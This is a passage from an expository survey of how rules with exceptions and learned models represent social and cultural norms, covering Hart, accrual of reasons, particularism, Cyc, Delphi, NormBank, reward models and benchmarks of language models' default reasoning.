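H. L. A. Hart discussed such cases in *The Concept of Law* (1961) under the name *open texture*, a term he took from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers an ordinary car. Whether it covers a bicycle or a child's electric car is less clear. Applied to logics of norms, the argument has three steps:

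1. A rule yields a conclusion only after someone has classified the case under the rule's terms.
2. Most of those terms have clear cases and doubtful ones.
3. A further rule for the doubtful cases contains terms of its own, which have doubtful cases too.

Ruth could say that anyone who accepts a drink is a guest, but then the plumber would count as a guest after accepting a glass of water to take a tablet. At some point a person has to judge whether someone is a guest, and the logic only takes that judgment as input.

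More careful drafting would help with cases that Ruth can foresee. But suppose a friend attends her party through a video screen on a wheeled robot, which rolls in from the wet street. Hart's explanation is that people who make rules can't foresee every combination of facts, so they haven't settled what they want in the ones they missed. Ruth still has to decide about the robot's wheels, because she has no existing opinion for a program to discover. A program that settled the matter by itself would be making that decision for her.

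The best reply is that people give reasons for how they classify a case, and a defeasible logic can represent those reasons. Prakken's *A Study of Accrual of Arguments, with Applications to Evidential Reasoning* mentions disputes in which several reasons favour the same interpretation of an open-textured term. The plumber is sitting at the table at Ruth's invitation, which is a reason to call her a guest, but Ruth is also paying her, which is a reason not to. So the logic can start before the case is classified, contrary to the objection, although someone still has to judge what counts as an invitation. This helps little with a word like "rude", because almost everyone accepts the norm "do not be rude" and nearly all the disagreement is about what is rude.

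### Two weak reasons against a strong one

If there are two reasons to call the plumber a guest and one reason not to, we need a way to combine the two reasons in favor. In *The Logic of Reasons*, Nair and Horty (2014) show with an example why a ranking of reasons is not enough. Max has been invited to a distant relative's wedding at an inconvenient time. Two aunts he likes, Olive and Petunia, will be there. He would not make the trip to see only one of them, but seeing both would make it worthwhile.

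Taken separately, seeing Olive and seeing Petunia are each outranked by the inconvenience, so the logic wrongly concludes that Max should stay at home. Verheij's *Accrual of arguments in defeasible argumentation* gives a legal example, in which a judge might let off a first offender who had only committed a robbery or only injured someone, but punish one who had done both.

We could add "seeing both aunts" as a separate reason and rank it above the inconvenience. Nair and Horty find it implausible that this reason is unrelated to the two simpler ones. If it comes from them, we need to know how, and reasons that each support an action do not always support it when combined. For example, two symptoms may each suggest a different disease that the same drug treats, but together suggest a third disease for which the drug is wrong. When Nair and Horty wrote, they knew of no successful account of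 how reasons combine.

Prakken had set out three principles that any such account should satisfy:

- *A combination can be weaker than its parts.* Heat and rain are each a reason not to go jogging, but a runner may mind them less together than separately.
- *The combination replaces its parts.* If heat and rain together are too weak to keep the runner at home, rain alone must not do so while it is also hot.
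- *Flawed reasons do not join the combination.* If the window is wet only because someone is cooking, the supposed rain does not count.

The first principle implies that we can't in general calculate the strength of a combination from the strengths of its parts.

One way to satisfy all three is to write a rule for every combination of reasons. Ten reasons for the same conclusion would need 1,023 rules. A program could generate them, but somebody would still have to determine the strength of each combination. Prakken sees a more serious problem in the treatment of unreliable witnesses. Suppose Andy and Bob both testify to the same thing, and a rule about pairs of witnesses replaces the rule about single ones. If Bob turns out to be unreliable, an exception to the single-witness rule doesn't stop his testimony from counting as half of the pair. The rule about pairs needs the same exception,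 and so does every rule about larger groups.

Prakken prefers to make combination part of the inference. The program first tests each reason separately, then collects the reasons that pass and compares the collections on each side. Prakken, in *Argument Accrual, ASPIC+ and Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, uses a later version of this method, in which the preference ordering compares sets of arguments. For Max, the ordering would be:

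{Olive} < {inconvenience}

{Petunia} < {inconvenience}

{inconvenience} < {Olive, Petunia}

If both aunts are coming, the only set that supports going is {Olive, Petunia}, which defeats the inconvenience. If Olive cancels, the set shrinks to {Petunia} before the comparison, and the inconvenience defeats it. The method can also represent the runner's case, since a pair can rank below each of its members. But the ordering of the sets is an input, so the method lets us state how reasons combine without explaining why they combine that way.

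Numerical weights would supply the ordering. If the inconvenience weighs 5 and each aunt weighs 3, the inconvenience outweighs one aunt but not two. The weak constraints of answer set programming add up penalties in this way. Plain addition gives the wrong result for heat and rain, because the weight of each depends on whether the other is present. Tucker (2022) argues in *A Holist Balance Scale* that the metaphor of a scale can accommodate weights that depend on context. Yu, Cai and colleagues formalise Tucker's theory in *Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation* and use weighted reasons to evaluate the strength of arguments.

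Weights make any two duties comparable, while a ranking can leave some uncompared. This is a disadvantage of weights, because some duties seem to have no common measure. Nair and Horty recall Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. If his duties were equal, a small added benefit on one side would decide between them, just as the offer of a lift home would decide between promises to dine tonight with each of two identical twins. But the offer of a lift to the port would hardly settle the student's choice. A partial ordering of sets can leave his duties uncompared and still let Max go to the wedding, so it seems the better choice for norms if someone can supply the comparisons.

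### Reasons that change sides

For some runners, Prakken notes, heat and rain together are a reason to go out. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy holds that reasons in general can change sides like this, and he defends *moral particularism*. *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), a seminar handout, gives one formulation of it, that there are no substantial, finite moral principles without exceptions. Default rules are compatible with that much, since they have exceptions. Dancy also holds that moral judgement does not depend on having a supply of principles, and one argument for this goes as follows:

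1. If moral judgement rested on fixed principles, a given feature would always count in the same direction.
2. Features do not always count in the same direction. That a remark would make everybody laugh is normally a reason to make it. If they would be laughing at a shy guest, it is a reason not to.
3. So moral judgement does not rest on fixed principles.

Horty, in *Reasons as Defaults*, answers this with undercutting defeaters. The case of the remark needs three default rules:

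- d1: If a remark would amuse people, make it.
- d2: If it would humiliate someone, d1 does not apply.
- d3: If it would amuse people by humiliating someone, do not make it.

For a harmless joke, only d1 applies, and the amusement is a reason to tell it. For a joke about the shy guest, d2 removes d1 from consideration and d3 supports keeping quiet. The amusement is now part of a reason against the joke. The three rules are the same in both cases, so the first premise is false because fixed rules can let a feature count for an action in one case and against it in another.

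Context can weaken a reason without removing it. Undercutting alone cannot represent this, because an undercut default does not count at all. In an example from Nair and Horty, Eric and Susan see Tweety from a distance and disagree about whether she is a bird. We then learn that Eric has poor eyesight, so his testimony is weaker but still counts. Horty's theory can handle this case because it also uses defaults to derive the priorities among defaults, so Eric's eyesight can be a reason to rank Susan's testimony higher. But the theory does not represent how much weaker Eric's testimony has become, which could matter if a third witness agreed with him.

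Horty's reply defeats the argument as stated, but it does not show that some finite set of defaults gets every case right. The shy guest may have asked his friends to make fun of him on his birthday, and then d2 and d3 need exceptions too. A particularist expects the need for further exceptions never to end. If it never does, particularism raises the same difficulty as Fay and the sleeping child, and default rules can be useful even though they are incomplete.

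Particularists hold that any feature can be a reason in a suitable context, so pain seems no different in kind from the colour of a shoelace. Some of them try to solve this problem by saying that pain is a reason by default. *Turning on Default Reasons* argues that most ways of distinguishing default reasons from other reasons are either implausible or too weak to solve the problem.

Even if Dancy is right about morality, he is less clearly right about social norms. A review of his 2004 book *Ethics without Principles* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises the possibility that ordinary people would do better with a simpler public code even if particularism is true. Dancy answers that morality is not a device people set up for a purpose. But Ruth's shoe rule, traffic laws and rules about medical records are such devices. People adopt them partly so that others can predict what they will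 have to do, and judging every case afresh would defeat that purpose.

### Norms that people follow but cannot state

Ruth can say what guests should do with their shoes. If we ask her when they should go home, she may only be able to say "when it's time", yet she notices at once if someone stays too long. People also stand closer together when they talk in a noisy room and further apart when they talk to a stranger, but few could give the distance or say what changes it.

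Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". Hubert Dreyfus, in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), argued that everyday understanding consists largely of skills rather than facts. If they are right, rules based on what people say about their culture will omit much of it. They may also distort the rest, because people asked for a rule tend to give one whether or not they follow it.

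Somebody may still be able to write down a norm that its followers can't state. Most English speakers, for example, can't state the rule that puts "big" before "red" in "a big red car", but they hear that "a red big car" is wrong, and linguists have worked out rules from such judgements. A researcher could likewise show Ruth's neighbours many short scenes of guests leaving, ask which guests stayed too long, and look for a rule that fits the answers. The work is slow, however, and linguists have not finished describing English. A program can also learn from the judgements directly, without anyone writing the rule.

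### What happened with Cyc

Cyc is the longest-running attempt to write down common sense by hand, and most of its rules hold only by default. Douglas Lenat's team began by entering knowledge one statement at a time, including things so obvious that no encyclopedia mentions them. In 1986 Lenat estimated that the work would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. In a 2025 history of the project, Yuxi Liu put the total at about 30 million statements, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. That is about 120 times as many entries as Lenat expected, although the later count includes simple facts as well as rules.

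In their textbook *Deep Learning* (2016), Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville retell an early failure of Cyc that illustrates why the work kept growing. Cyc processed a story about a man called Fred who was shaving with an electric razor. It had a rule that people have no electrical parts, but it treated the razor as part of Fred while he shaved, so it queried whether he was still a person. No one had thought to enter the fact that a razor isn't part of the person using it, because people don't normally need to say so.

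Cyc did have practical uses. At the Cleveland Clinic, for example, it helped medical researchers turn questions in English into database searches for patients who fitted a study. In such projects, staff could add the knowledge their field required and check the results.

The machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos considers Cyc a failure because it needed an endless supply of new entries and could not learn for itself. Lenat defended it until his death in 2023, and in a paper that year he and Gary Marcus argued that language models could become more trustworthy by drawing on systems like Cyc. Ernest Davis and Marcus complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc could do. Much of its knowledge was also private, so outsiders could not easily tell whether a wrong answer came from a missing fact, a badly chosen rule or a search that ran out of time.

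Cyc is therefore good evidence that encoding common sense takes far more statements than its designers expected, and that people overlook what they find obvious. It is weaker evidence that the task is impossible, and we can learn little from it about smaller tasks. The house rules of a care home, or a hospital's rules about who may see a record, are closer in size to the Cleveland Clinic project than to the whole of common sense, and staff are there to notice when a rule gives an absurd answer.

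## Learning norms and cultures from data

Cyc's staff had to think of every rule before they could enter it. The alternative is to collect people's judgements about particular cases and train a model to match them. The model can then score cases that nobody has judged. It consists of a very large set of numbers, with no shoe rule or list of exceptions that Ruth could read or edit. To find out how it scores a guest in leg braces, she has to enter that case and check the output.

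### Delphi and its critics

The Allen Institute for AI put a system of this kind, Delphi, online in October 2021. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), Jiang, Hwang and colleagues describe how they built it by training a language model with 11 billion parameters on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. The judgements came from crowdworkers, most of them educated, white and living in the United States. According to the first report on the system, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the dataset keeps their judgements unchanged.

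Delphi's answers matched the crowdworkers' labels 92.8 per cent of the time on situations that were not in its training data. GPT-4, a general language model from 2023, matched them 79.5 per cent of the time without examples in its prompt. The comparison partly measures familiarity with the labels, since the older GPT-3 rose from 60.2 to 82.8 per cent once its prompt included examples. Delphi reached 86.9 per cent when trained on a thousandth of its data, or fewer than 2,000 judgements, so much of its knowledge of norms probably came from the underlying language model.

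*Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) reports that Delphi classified 80.4 per cent of acts correctly as good, discretionary or bad, and 94.5 per cent when good and discretionary counted as one class. Most of its mistakes were therefore between good acts and merely allowed ones, a distinction close to that between obligation and permission.

Delphi handles some exceptions without a rule for them. Its verdict on killing a bear is "it's wrong", but killing a bear to save a child is "okay", and killing one to please a child is wrong. In an example from Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, ignoring a phone call from your boss is bad, with or without the detail "during workdays", but justifiable if you are in a meeting. The developers chose these examples, though, and visitors to the website soon got worse verdicts. Carnegie Council's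 *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that it seemed fairly easy to get racist, sexist or pro-genocidal ones. A disclaimer appeared on the site within days.

Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a description of what their participants think. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects that a system that gives moral verdicts can't remain merely descriptive. A moral judgement is about how people ought to act, so issuing one creates or reinforces a norm. A description of people's opinions can also include conflicting judgements without contradicting itself, but a set of verdicts can't.

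The objection seems right about Delphi's wording. *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling* (Fitzgerald, 2024) contrasts the verdict "you should do your homework" with the description "these annotators think doing homework is good". Rewording Delphi's verdicts as descriptions would answer much of the objection, but a robot in Ruth's hallway would still need a policy for acting on what the annotators think.

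### NormBank's norms with conditions

In *NormBank*, Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) collected judgements of behaviour along with the conditions under which each judgement holds. They gave annotators in the United States a setting and a behaviour, and asked for circumstances in which that behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected. For example, spitting at a dentist's office is unexpected from the dentist or from a patient who is checking in. They collected 155,423 norms, with conditions that cover people's roles and attributes, the surroundings and what else people are doing.

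Ziems and colleagues explicitly aim at non-monotonic reasoning. In one of their examples, it is usually okay to drink soda while working, and usually okay for a waiter to drink soda, but not for a waiter to drink soda while working. The two general rules agree, so a default logic would conclude that the working waiter may drink soda until someone added a third rule. NormBank's format can record the combination directly, but nobody can list every combination, so Ziems and colleagues also trained neural models on NormBank to fill in missing cases.

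The labels mix the two meanings of "norm". "Expected" covers both what duty requires and what people very probably do, while "unexpected" covers both what is taboo and what is improbable. If most drivers speed but condemn speeding, it would fit both labels. Other people checked a sample of the entries and judged 73 per cent to be normative, but a majority of checkers considered only about half fully correct.

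### Learning from comparisons

Developers of language models often ask people which of two answers is better. They use the choices to train a *reward model*, which gives each answer y to a question x a score r(x, y). The usual formula, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, turns a difference in scores into a probability:

P(y₁ is preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

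Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 per cent probability of being chosen, and a lead of one point raises an answer's probability to 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Developers can then train a language model to produce answers with high scores, or have it write several answers and keep the one that scores highest.

Suppose 70 of 100 townspeople prefer a host who asks for shoes off, and 30 prefer one who doesn't. The best fit scores the first host higher by ln(70/30), or about 0.85 points. The scores accurately reflect the size of the minority, but a system that always picks the highest score will always choose the majority's preference. The scores also omit people's reasons and roles. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) gives the example of nurses, who may focus on holistic care, and physicians, who may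 focus on diagnosis and treatment. If we pool their preferences, we may lose the difference between the two professions' norms.

Yuan, Ye and colleagues (September 2026) applied this method to culture in *CRISP*. They started with 1,636 written norms from three existing collections and had GPT-5.5 write scenes in which a norm matters but is not stated. This produced 4,192 questions about 19 cultures. Other language models answered the questions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the norm in its prompt, scored each answer from 1 to 5. Yuan and colleagues used these scores to pair better answers with worse ones and trained their reward models on the pairs. They held out 222 questions as a test called NormCompass.

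In one scene, colleagues in Germany give someone a present at a workplace farewell, where the norm is to open it straight away. One answer is to open it in front of the group, and another is to thank everyone warmly and open it later in private. The second answer is polite but breaks the norm. The general reward models rank it higher, whereas CRISP ranks the first answer higher.

In a broader test, each reward model chose the best of 16 answers. The table shows CRISP and the two general models that did best on each test. CultureForest is a separate set of questions with its own scoring method.

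| Method of choosing | Parameters | NormCompass (1 to 5) | CultureForest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | none | 3.60 | 56.93 |
| CRISP | 4 billion | 3.92 | 60.23 |
| INF-ORM, a general reward model | 70 billion | 3.83 | 55.44 |
| QRM, a general reward model | 27 billion | 3.80 | 56.23 |

GPT-5.6 Sol also graded the NormCompass answers, so CRISP had partly learned to predict the grader's judgments. The CultureForest result is better evidence, although some of the same researchers made that test. All seven general reward models scored below chance on it, which suggests that general standards for a good answer can mislead on questions about culture.

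Two people also marked 100 answers, and GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. They too had the written norm, so they could check answers against it, but their marks do not show whether people in that culture hold the norm.

### Learners that produce rules

Learning from examples does not have to end in a set of unreadable numbers. *Inductive logic programming* searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. Shakerin, Salazar and Gupta (2017), in *A New Algorithm to Automate Inductive Learning of Default Theories*, describe a version called FOLD that learns rules with exceptions. Suppose it has records of five callers at Ruth's house. Anna and Dan are guests who should take off their shoes. Ben and Gus are guests in leg braces who need not, and neither need the postman, who is not a guest. The program works roughly as follows:

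1. It looks for a condition that picks out the people who should take off their shoes. "Guest" covers Anna and Dan and leaves out the postman, but it also covers Ben and Gus.
2. If no extra condition separates the two pairs, the program reverses the task and looks for something that Ben and Gus share and that Anna and Dan lack. It finds the brace.
3. It makes the brace an exception to the rule about guests:

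```
off(X) :- guest(X), not ab(X).
ab(X)  :- brace(X).
```

Here `ab` stands for "abnormal". These rules have the same form as the answer set program we wrote by hand. But if Ben and Gus are also the only guests with beards, the records support an exception for beards just as well. Ruth could spot that mistake by reading the rules, and a few more records would correct it. The learning program also can't find an exception that depends on a feature nobody has recorded.

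Susan and Michael Anderson's GenEth applies inductive logic programming to ethical dilemmas. Ethicists rate how far each of two actions satisfies or violates certain duties, and say which is better. The program then searches for a principle that yields all their choices. An earlier system by the Andersons dealt with patients who refuse treatment. It learned that a care worker should challenge the refusal if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and the refusal would cause harm or forgo a great benefit. Doctors who disagree with this principle can point to the part they think is wrong.

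People's testimony about norms is often unreliable or contradictory. *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts* (Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, 2017) therefore combines deontic logic with the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence, giving each learned norm an interval that shows how certain it is. *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms* (Olson and Forbus, 2022) uses the same theory. The lower end of its interval measures how much of the evidence supports a norm, and the upper end how much is compatible with it. The program adopts the norm if the interval's midpoint is at least 0.9.

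Suppose a neighbour tells Iris that shoes are forbidden indoors, and she gives this report a weight of 0.8. The other 0.2 stays uncommitted, so the interval runs from 0.8 to 1. Its midpoint is 0.9, and a program with this evidence would adopt the norm. A second neighbour then says that shoes are optional, and this report gets a weight of 0.6. The four ways of combining the reports have these weights:

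- The reports contradict each other: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.
- Only the first counts, so shoes are forbidden: 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32.
- Only the second counts, so shoes are optional: 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.
- Neither counts: 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08.

Dempster's rule discards the contradiction and divides the other weights by their total, 0.52. The interval for "forbidden" now runs from 0.32/0.52 to 0.40/0.52, or from about 0.62 to 0.77. The midpoint is below 0.9, so the program no longer accepts the norm.

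Such a learner can still pick up bad norms from bad teachers. Olson and Forbus tested this with 133 descriptions of misbehaviour from studies of moral development, including hitting people and eating with one's fingers. They reversed the labels so that the training data made all of these acts obligatory. One version of the program had five fixed principles, such as a ban on harming anyone, that testimony could not override. Olson and Forbus report that this version still judged moral cases correctly and learned the reversed conventions. We would want this behaviour, since a society could require people to eat with their fingers.

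### The two approaches compared

Learning from examples has the clearest advantage for norms that nobody has stated. Delphi labels "throwing a metal ball" dangerous and "throwing a meat ball" rude, though hardly anyone would think to write a rule for the second case. Olson and Forbus's program, by contrast, cannot extend a ban on smoking in homes to coffee shops unless it has evidence about coffee shops or a wider principle that covers both. Learning to generalise in this way remains future work. Producing rules as output therefore doesn't by itself give a program the coverage of a large language model.

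Written rules handle exceptions more reliably than learned models but cover fewer of them. A program with a rule about braces applies it every time, but ignores any excuse it has no rule for. A learned model can respond to any detail, but it may respond wrongly. Fitzgerald tested a classifier that was 99.8 per cent accurate on a collection called Moral Stories by making small changes to the stories, sometimes of only three to five words, that reversed the correct verdict. Accuracy fell to as low as 51 per cent, close to chance. Fitzgerald wrote the changes and new labels for a few hundred stories, and the classifier is older and simpler than current language models. The result still shows that high accuracy on ordinary cases is poor evidence that a model can recognise exceptions.

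If Ruth changed her shoe rule yesterday, she can update a program by editing one line, but a trained model still reflects the judgements that went into it. Old data can sometimes help predict changes that grow out of existing attitudes. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) cites a study in which a language model using texts from an earlier period forecast the arguments that political partisans would make in later crises. But old texts could not reveal the change Ruth announced yesterday. She could put the new rule in a language model's prompt, but then she is stating a rule again, and she has to make sure the prompt always contains it.

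Minority views can disappear from learned models without anyone deciding to remove them. One NormBank annotator, probably familiar with a Cambodian tradition called Pithi Srang Preah, labelled honouring one's ancestors as normal for Cambodians at their New Year. Another, who did not know the tradition, labelled it unexpected. If most of the checkers don't know the tradition either, a majority vote will reject the better-informed answer. A logic with separate contexts can protect the Cambodian norm from other people's judgements by giving it its own context. But somebody who knows the tradition has to write the norm down, and a small community may have no one on the project.

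Rules are clearly better than models trained on data at giving traceable reasons. Asked about kicking a dog, Olson and Forbus's program proves that a dog is an agent, that kicking an agent is a way of harming it, and that harming an agent is forbidden. Someone who rejects the conclusion can reject one of those steps. According to Carnegie Council, Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children "okay" but spending $15 billion "wasteful". Delphi provides no steps that a reader could inspect to see why the verdicts differ. A language model can write out reasons, but those reasons may not be what produced the answer.

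Jiang and colleagues argue that learning from many people's judgements reduces the need for researchers to apply their own. Olson and Forbus relied on their own judgement when they chose the five principles, and where earlier studies disagreed about whether an act was immoral or only unconventional, they changed the labels to fit the principles. But CRISP also depended on many choices by its developers, who selected the collections of norms, used one language model to extract more than half of the norms from quiz questions, and used another to rate which answers were better. Researchers have a great deal of influence either way, but outsiders can find and dispute five stated principles more easily than a bias spread over thousands of labels.

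### Culture as averages and fixed traits

Some social scientists think the usual way of teaching culture to language models is fundamentally wrong. In *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025) criticize developers for treating culture as a set of facts, such as "Singaporeans value being on time", and for using nationality, ethnicity or religion as a proxy for it. They say developers rarely define what a culturally aligned answer would be, so in practice the model's output and the benchmark define it.

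In *Against 'softmaxing' culture*, Mwesigwa (2025) objects to averaging. The softmax function, which language models use to turn scores into probabilities, favours the outputs with the highest scores. Mwesigwa argues that frequent expressions crowd out rare ones in the same way, and that people then mistake what is probable for what is appropriate. Mwesigwa also criticises the widespread use of Geert Hofstede's dimensions, which describe whole societies by traits such as individualism and acceptance of hierarchy.

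Some developers accept part of the criticism. Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026), in the Google Research paper *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI*, concede that existing tests often reduce culture to isolated data points. Yuan and colleagues warn that their data may simplify varied practices. They count Hong Kong under China and Zulu norms under South Africa in their statistics, though not in the data itself.

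The objection to averaging applies less to written rules, because writing one doesn't involve computing an average, and its context can be as small as a single household. But a rule such as "people in this town take off their shoes" still selects one custom and leaves out the dissenters. It also doesn't record how many dissenters there are, whereas a reward model's scores reflect the size of a minority.

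The objection to fixed traits applies at least as much to written rules. "Guests in the town take off their shoes" is the kind of static fact Orlowski and colleagues have in mind, and the CARESSES robots also started from information about national groups. Default rules allow for individuals who differ and state the conditions under which a custom holds. This is a small step towards Mwesigwa's proposal that researchers ask "when is culture?" before they ask what it is. But a condition such as "at a formal dinner" describes the situation without explaining what the custom means to the people there.

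Orlowski and colleagues illustrate the importance of meaning with an example from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz. A twitch and a wink can be the same movement of the eyelid, but only the wink is a message. Someone has to decide that the movement was a wink before a rule about winking can apply. A language model can at least guess from the surrounding conversation, so this part of the criticism applies more strongly to rules than to learned models.

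Orlowski and colleagues recommend choosing a narrow setting, deciding what a good answer would be there, and having users and ethnographers judge the results. They report no trial of this approach, but some evidence suggests that the usual tests are inadequate. Li cites a 2025 study by Khan and colleagues, which found that surveys of language models' cultural values did not give stable results. In some cases, a model's apparent alignment with a culture came from how the researchers had designed the test.

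## Language models tested on exceptions, and systems that add a logic

A language model may learn the right norms in training and still apply them badly. Suppose Ruth puts her shoe rule and the exemption for leg braces in a model's prompt. This helps Ben only if the model withdraws its first conclusion when told about his brace. Researchers have tested this kind of reasoning with short artificial problems that have known answers. Other researchers use the model only to translate norms into rules and leave the reasoning to a logic.

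### "Birds fly" and "all birds fly"

Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models on 20 patterns of default reasoning. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are a baseline and don't describe current systems. The rules were *generics*, general statements such as "birds fly" that contain no word like "all" or "most". A typical question asked whether a model could reasonably infer from "dogs have a tail" and "David is a dog" that David has a tail. The model could answer only yes or no. Each pattern had 20 such questions and a matching set with invented words such as "zarpies", so that a model could not rely on what it had read about dogs.

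The patterns include familiar cases such as Tweety the penguin, Nixon the Quaker and Republican, and Fido, a three-legged dog who should still be presumed hairy, just as Ben should still greet Ruth. On the 15 patterns that Kirkpatrick and Sterken considered uncontroversial, Claude 3 Opus was right 96.5 per cent of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 96.0 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Seven models scored close to chance, and three scored far below it. Asking models to reason step by step often made them worse. Among those that had scored above 75 per cent, accuracy fell by 11 points on average, though two versions of GPT-4o improved. Swapping the order of two premises also changed the scores, although the order should not matter in any of these logics.

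The answer key came from expert judgements in the literature, and part of it is debatable. One of the uncontroversial patterns is to infer "Mary isn't an adult" from "adults have driving licences" and "Mary doesn't have a driving licence". Rational closure supports this inference, but Reiter's logic doesn't, because its defaults apply only from condition to conclusion. With norms, the inference would often be a mistake. If guests should take off their shoes and Dan has kept his on, he may be a guest who has broken the rule.

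For eight patterns, Kirkpatrick and Sterken also compared three versions of each question. In the simplest pattern, these were:

1. Given "cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat", can we reasonably infer that Chuck is cute? (Yes.)
2. Given the same premises, does it follow deductively? (No, because Chuck may be an exception.)
3. Given "all cats are cute" instead, does it follow deductively? (Yes.)

Averaged over the 28 models, the share of yes answers was 80.5 per cent for the first version and about 75 per cent for each of the other two, so adding the word "all" made almost no difference. The models that did well on the first version tended to do badly on the second. They may have read the generic as a universal statement, or they may just have been biased towards answering yes, which would produce the same result.

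The models did much better when the premises stated that Tweety does not fly. In 87 per cent of cases, they correctly did not infer that she flies. Ben's case is harder because his brace doesn't directly contradict the conclusion. A model has to connect the brace with the rule that makes it an excuse.

### Giving up a conclusion

Kirkpatrick and Sterken supplied all the premises at once, but Ruth's household computer learns about Ben a little at a time. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tests models in this situation, using a program that generates conversations. Each conversation starts with some general rules, a few individuals and a hypothesis about one of them. New facts then arrive one by one, and after each one the model is asked whether the hypothesis holds and must answer yes, no or unknown. An algorithm computes the correct answer from the rules. The names are invented words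 such as "Kitylu", so that a model cannot answer from memory. The full test has 900 conversations and 18,390 questions.

Sadhu and colleagues looked in particular at turns where the model had just answered yes and the next fact either supported or defeated that answer. They define the *bias gap* as the accuracy on supporting facts minus the accuracy on defeating ones. A model with a large gap tends to keep its yes even when the new fact defeats it. The table gives the gap in percentage points for six of the ten configurations tested. "Inheritance" refers to conversations in which properties pass from a class to its subclasses unless something blocks them.

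| Model | Gap, default rules | Gap, inheritance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94 | 25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67 | 30 |
| Qwen3-32B with extended thinking | 1 | 7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55 | 36 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 9 | 25 |

With default rules, GPT-5.1 correctly withdrew its answer on only 3.5 per cent of the turns that defeated that answer. GPT-5.1 is older than GPT-5.6 Sol, which graded CRISP's answers, and Sadhu and colleagues list it as a standard model rather than one that reasons at length before answering. Extended thinking almost removed the bias in Qwen3-32B, and the comparison is fairly convincing because only that setting changed. But GPT-5-mini, which also reasons before it answers, still had a gap of 67 points with default rules.

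In the conversations about default rules, a second question asked whether the new fact had strengthened the hypothesis, weakened it or made no difference. GPT-5-mini correctly chose "weakened" on 95 per cent of the defeating turns, but corrected its answer about the hypothesis on only 20 per cent of them. Sadhu and colleagues treat this as an inconsistency, which it is under the rules of the test, because the new fact settles whether the hypothesis holds. In ordinary English, though, evidence can weaken a belief without overturning it, so some of the failures may come from how the models understood the question. Asking about the effect first widened the gap for Qwen3-32B without thinking from 67 to 82 points.

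A model that rarely changes its answers has one advantage, which is that irrelevant facts seldom mislead it. In the conversations about branching hierarchies of classes, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly changed its answer after 36 per cent of the facts that had no bearing on the hypothesis, while GPT-5.1 did so after fewer than 1 per cent. Ruth needs a system that reacts to Ben's brace and ignores the colour of his hair. GPT-5.1 is good at ignoring irrelevant facts but very bad at reacting to relevant ones. Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that how people would do on the same conversations is unknown.

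### Following a whole dispute

*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on small disputes written in ASPIC+, a framework that builds arguments from strict and defeasible rules. In six of its twelve kinds of task, the model analyses a dispute, for example by working out which claims to accept or why a claim fails. In the other six, it has to change the dispute, for example by adding a rule or a preference that rescues a defeated claim. A program then recomputes the outcome to check whether the change worked. The 1,440 problems are divided into 15 levels, with longer and more entangled disputes at the higher levels.

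Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, solving 82.4 per cent of the problems at its highest reasoning setting. It solved 88.1 per cent of the problems in the lowest five levels and 76.5 per cent of those in the highest five. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came next with 62.9 per cent, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 45.0 per cent. Deveci and colleagues did not test Claude or OpenAI's proprietary GPT models, which are among the leading systems.

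A problem counts as solved only if the whole answer is right. When Gemini 3.8 Flash had to explain why a claim fails, it earned 93.6 per cent of the partial marks but got only 57.5 per cent of the answers completely right. The stricter score is often the relevant one for norms, because a program that identifies nine of ten defeated claims could still wrongly conclude from the tenth that Ben owes an apology.

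Scores also varied with how the framework compares two arguments. Suppose we presume on thin evidence that the thing on Ben's leg is a brace, and then apply Ruth's firm rule about braces. Under the *last-link* principle, this argument is as strong as its last defeasible step, which is Ruth's rule. Under the *weakest-link* principle, it is only as strong as the presumption. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 92.9 per cent of the last-link problems and 71.8 per cent of the weakest-link ones. Deveci and colleagues generated the two groups of problems separately, so differences between the disputes may explain part of the gap.

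They also used the checking program to train a small model, Qwen3.5-4B. The model attempted newly generated problems and received a reward when its answer passed the check. On problems it had never seen, its score rose from 20.4 to 53.3 per cent. Most of the gain came from tasks that involve changing a dispute, where the score rose from 24.4 to 80.0 per cent. On tasks that involve analysing one, the score rose only from 16.4 to 26.6 per cent.

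Little of this carried over to other tests of defeasible reasoning. Scores on five of them changed by −0.3 to +2.0 points. On a sixth, accuracy on the non-monotonic reasoning questions fell by 2.0 points. One of the five, Belief-R, tests whether a model revises an earlier conclusion when new evidence requires it. The model almost never did so, before or after training. This was one training run on one small model, so training might carry over better with another model or reward.

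### From invented words to house rules

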